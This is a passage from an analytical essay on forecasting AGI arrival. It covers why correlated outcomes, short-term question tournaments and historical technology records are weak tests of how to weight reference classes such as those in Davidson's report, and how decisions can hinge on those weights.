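A fairly mild shared cause can produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose AI progress over some period is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that events of a certain kind happen 30% of the time when it is fast and 12% when it is slow. The overall frequency is then 21%, and the correlation between any two outcomes is $0.09^2/(0.21 \times 0.79)$, or 0.049. If the frequencies were 37% and 5% instead, the correlation would be 0.15, and even an unlimited number of questions would provide only about as much information as six or seven independent ones.

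With an effective sample size of 20, a test would detect the difference between forecasts of 33% and 21% only about one time in ten. The forecasts would have to be about 51 points apart for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Choosing questions so that each scheme gives the higher forecast on half of them can reduce this problem. The calculation assumes that one scheme always gives the higher forecast, so fast progress helps it on every question. With a balanced set, a shared surprise helps each scheme on some questions and hurts it on others, and much of the effect cancels. But schemes for AI often differ because one puts more weight on classes with fast progress, and that scheme will give higher forecasts on nearly every question about what AI will achieve.

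### Short-term questions about AI

Many questions about AI resolve within months, such as what a model will score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), how much a company will spend on computing, or when the next release will come. A tournament could score hundreds of these questions in a year.

Such a tournament would be useful, but its evidence would build up slowly. Suppose questions that resolve in the same year have a correlation of 0.05, and different years are independent. With a hundred questions a year, the tournament would need about 20 years to provide as much evidence as 340 independent questions, and with a thousand a year it would still need about 17. It would take longer if fast progress tends to last for several years, because the years would then be correlated too.

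Shared surprises also make forecasters' mistakes look more numerous than they are. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance to each of four high benchmark scores, and models achieve all four. If the outcomes were independent, their joint chance under the panel's forecasts would be 1 in 10,000, and the result would be very strong evidence against those forecasts. If one advance led to all four, the joint chance could be as high as 1 in 10. The four scores would still be a good reason to expect faster progress on similar benchmarks, but they might be little more evidence about the panel's judgement than a single score would be.

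Even a long record of short-term questions might test the wrong weights. A forecaster predicting next year's benchmark score would probably use the recent trend and the history of similar benchmarks. Neither is among Davidson's four classes, and examples from those classes, such as the Neolithic Revolution, wouldn't help predict the score. An experiment on these questions could show how much weight to give the recent trend, but not whether ambitious scientific goals deserve more weight than conjectures.

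Accuracy on rare events is also hard to test. A forecaster can do well on hundreds of questions with chances between 30% and 70% and still say 2% when the right answer is 6%. Anyone relying on that forecast is three times as likely to be caught unprepared as they expect, but the error worsens the Brier score by an average of only 0.0016 per question. Detecting it would take about 1,100 independent questions on events that rare. Tournaments could include more unlikely events, such as a tenfold rise in spending within a year, but these would probably share causes too.

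Short-term questions are more useful for checking a model's inputs. Davidson's estimates based on computing average 11% for 2036 if developers spend at most $100 million on computing for a single system by then, and 20% if they spend up to $100 billion. Resolved questions about spending can replace the spending assumption with a fact, but they don't show how much weight the computing-based estimate should get.

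### Older technologies as a substitute

A researcher could instead apply the method to technologies whose outcomes are known. Davidson suggested listing what people in 1920 thought would be a big deal in the twentieth century and checking whether the method would have been well calibrated. He also suggested collecting technological predictions from 1850 to 1920 that seemed highly ambitious or crazy at the time and counting how many came true. He left both tests for future research. His report does check the method on other technologies that scientists are now pursuing, but it compares those forecasts with what he finds plausible, so it doesn't test the method against known outcomes.

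A list drawn from old sources by a fixed rule would include failures, unlike his 11 projects, which all succeeded. It could reveal a method that is far too optimistic, as in the example with 20 technologies. But a test of weights needs hundreds of technologies, and many would depend on the same things, such as cheap electricity, better engines or the two world wars.

Suppose a test on 200 technologies finds that equal weights beat similarity weights by an average of 0.004 in Brier score, but that similarity weights do better by 0.012 among the 50 technologies that seem most like AI. A forecaster who relies on the full set would use equal weights for AI, while one who relies on the 50 would use similarity weights. To choose between them, the forecaster has to judge how much the 50 most similar technologies should count compared with the rest, which is the original problem of choosing weights.

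The data can't settle it either. If the improvement varies as much between questions as in the running example, the standard error for 50 independent technologies is 0.014, which is larger than the 0.012 advantage. People would also disagree about which 50 to choose. Electricity resembles AI in having many uses, spaceflight in needing huge budgets, and the digital computer in its physical basis. Someone who knows which weights perform better on which technologies could easily find reasons to choose a set of technologies that favors particular weights.

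A forward-looking test would avoid hindsight but not the problem of resemblance. Researchers could list several hundred current research goals, record each scheme's forecasts for them, and score those forecasts in 2042, but the results would come too late to help with forecasts for 2036.

### Using weights without a test

Anyone who combines reference classes has to weight them, and forecasters who refuse to choose weights usually end up using equal weights or a single favourite class. Davidson argues that using a few classes as well as possible is better than using none. Writing down the weights also lets other people see why they disagree. Two forecasters who say 4% and 15% may discover that one counts calendar years and the other counts computing power, and can then debate that choice. Davidson provides an online tool where readers can enter their own inputs.

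Precise weights may not matter much for ordinary accuracy. If the right chance is 4%, forecasting 8% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. The forecaster gains far more by avoiding Laplace's original rule, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 91% chance within the first ten years of research. Excluding such forecasts requires only rough judgements about which past cases are relevant.

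Decisions can be much more sensitive to the weights. Suppose a precaution uses 6 units of resources and would prevent a loss of 100 units if AGI arrived by 2036. It is worth taking if the chance of that is above 6%, so a forecast of 8% supports it and a forecast of 4% does not. The choice would then depend on weights that someone set by intuition and that no one can check against any existing record.

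Numbers can also make a forecast seem to rest on more evidence than it does. Davidson calls his arguments from all four classes fairly weak and says that more than one significant figure is meaningless. He also sometimes adjusted the inputs when the resulting forecast seemed unreasonable. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it means the final figure partly reflects what he already thought about AGI. Someone who began with a different view could make equally careful adjustments and reach a different figure between 1% and 18%.

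Equal weights did well on short records of similar forecasts, but Davidson thinks his reference classes differ greatly in relevance. With equal weights, a forecaster who added immortality and teleportation to the list would also get a lower answer than one who added the atom bomb and antibiotics.

For a decision like the one above, showing the forecast under several sets of weights is safer than reporting only the average. If the precaution is worthwhile at 1%, nobody needs to settle the weights. If it is worthwhile at 8% but not at 4%, the decision-makers should know that the answer depends on an untested judgement, and they may do better with a cheaper precaution.
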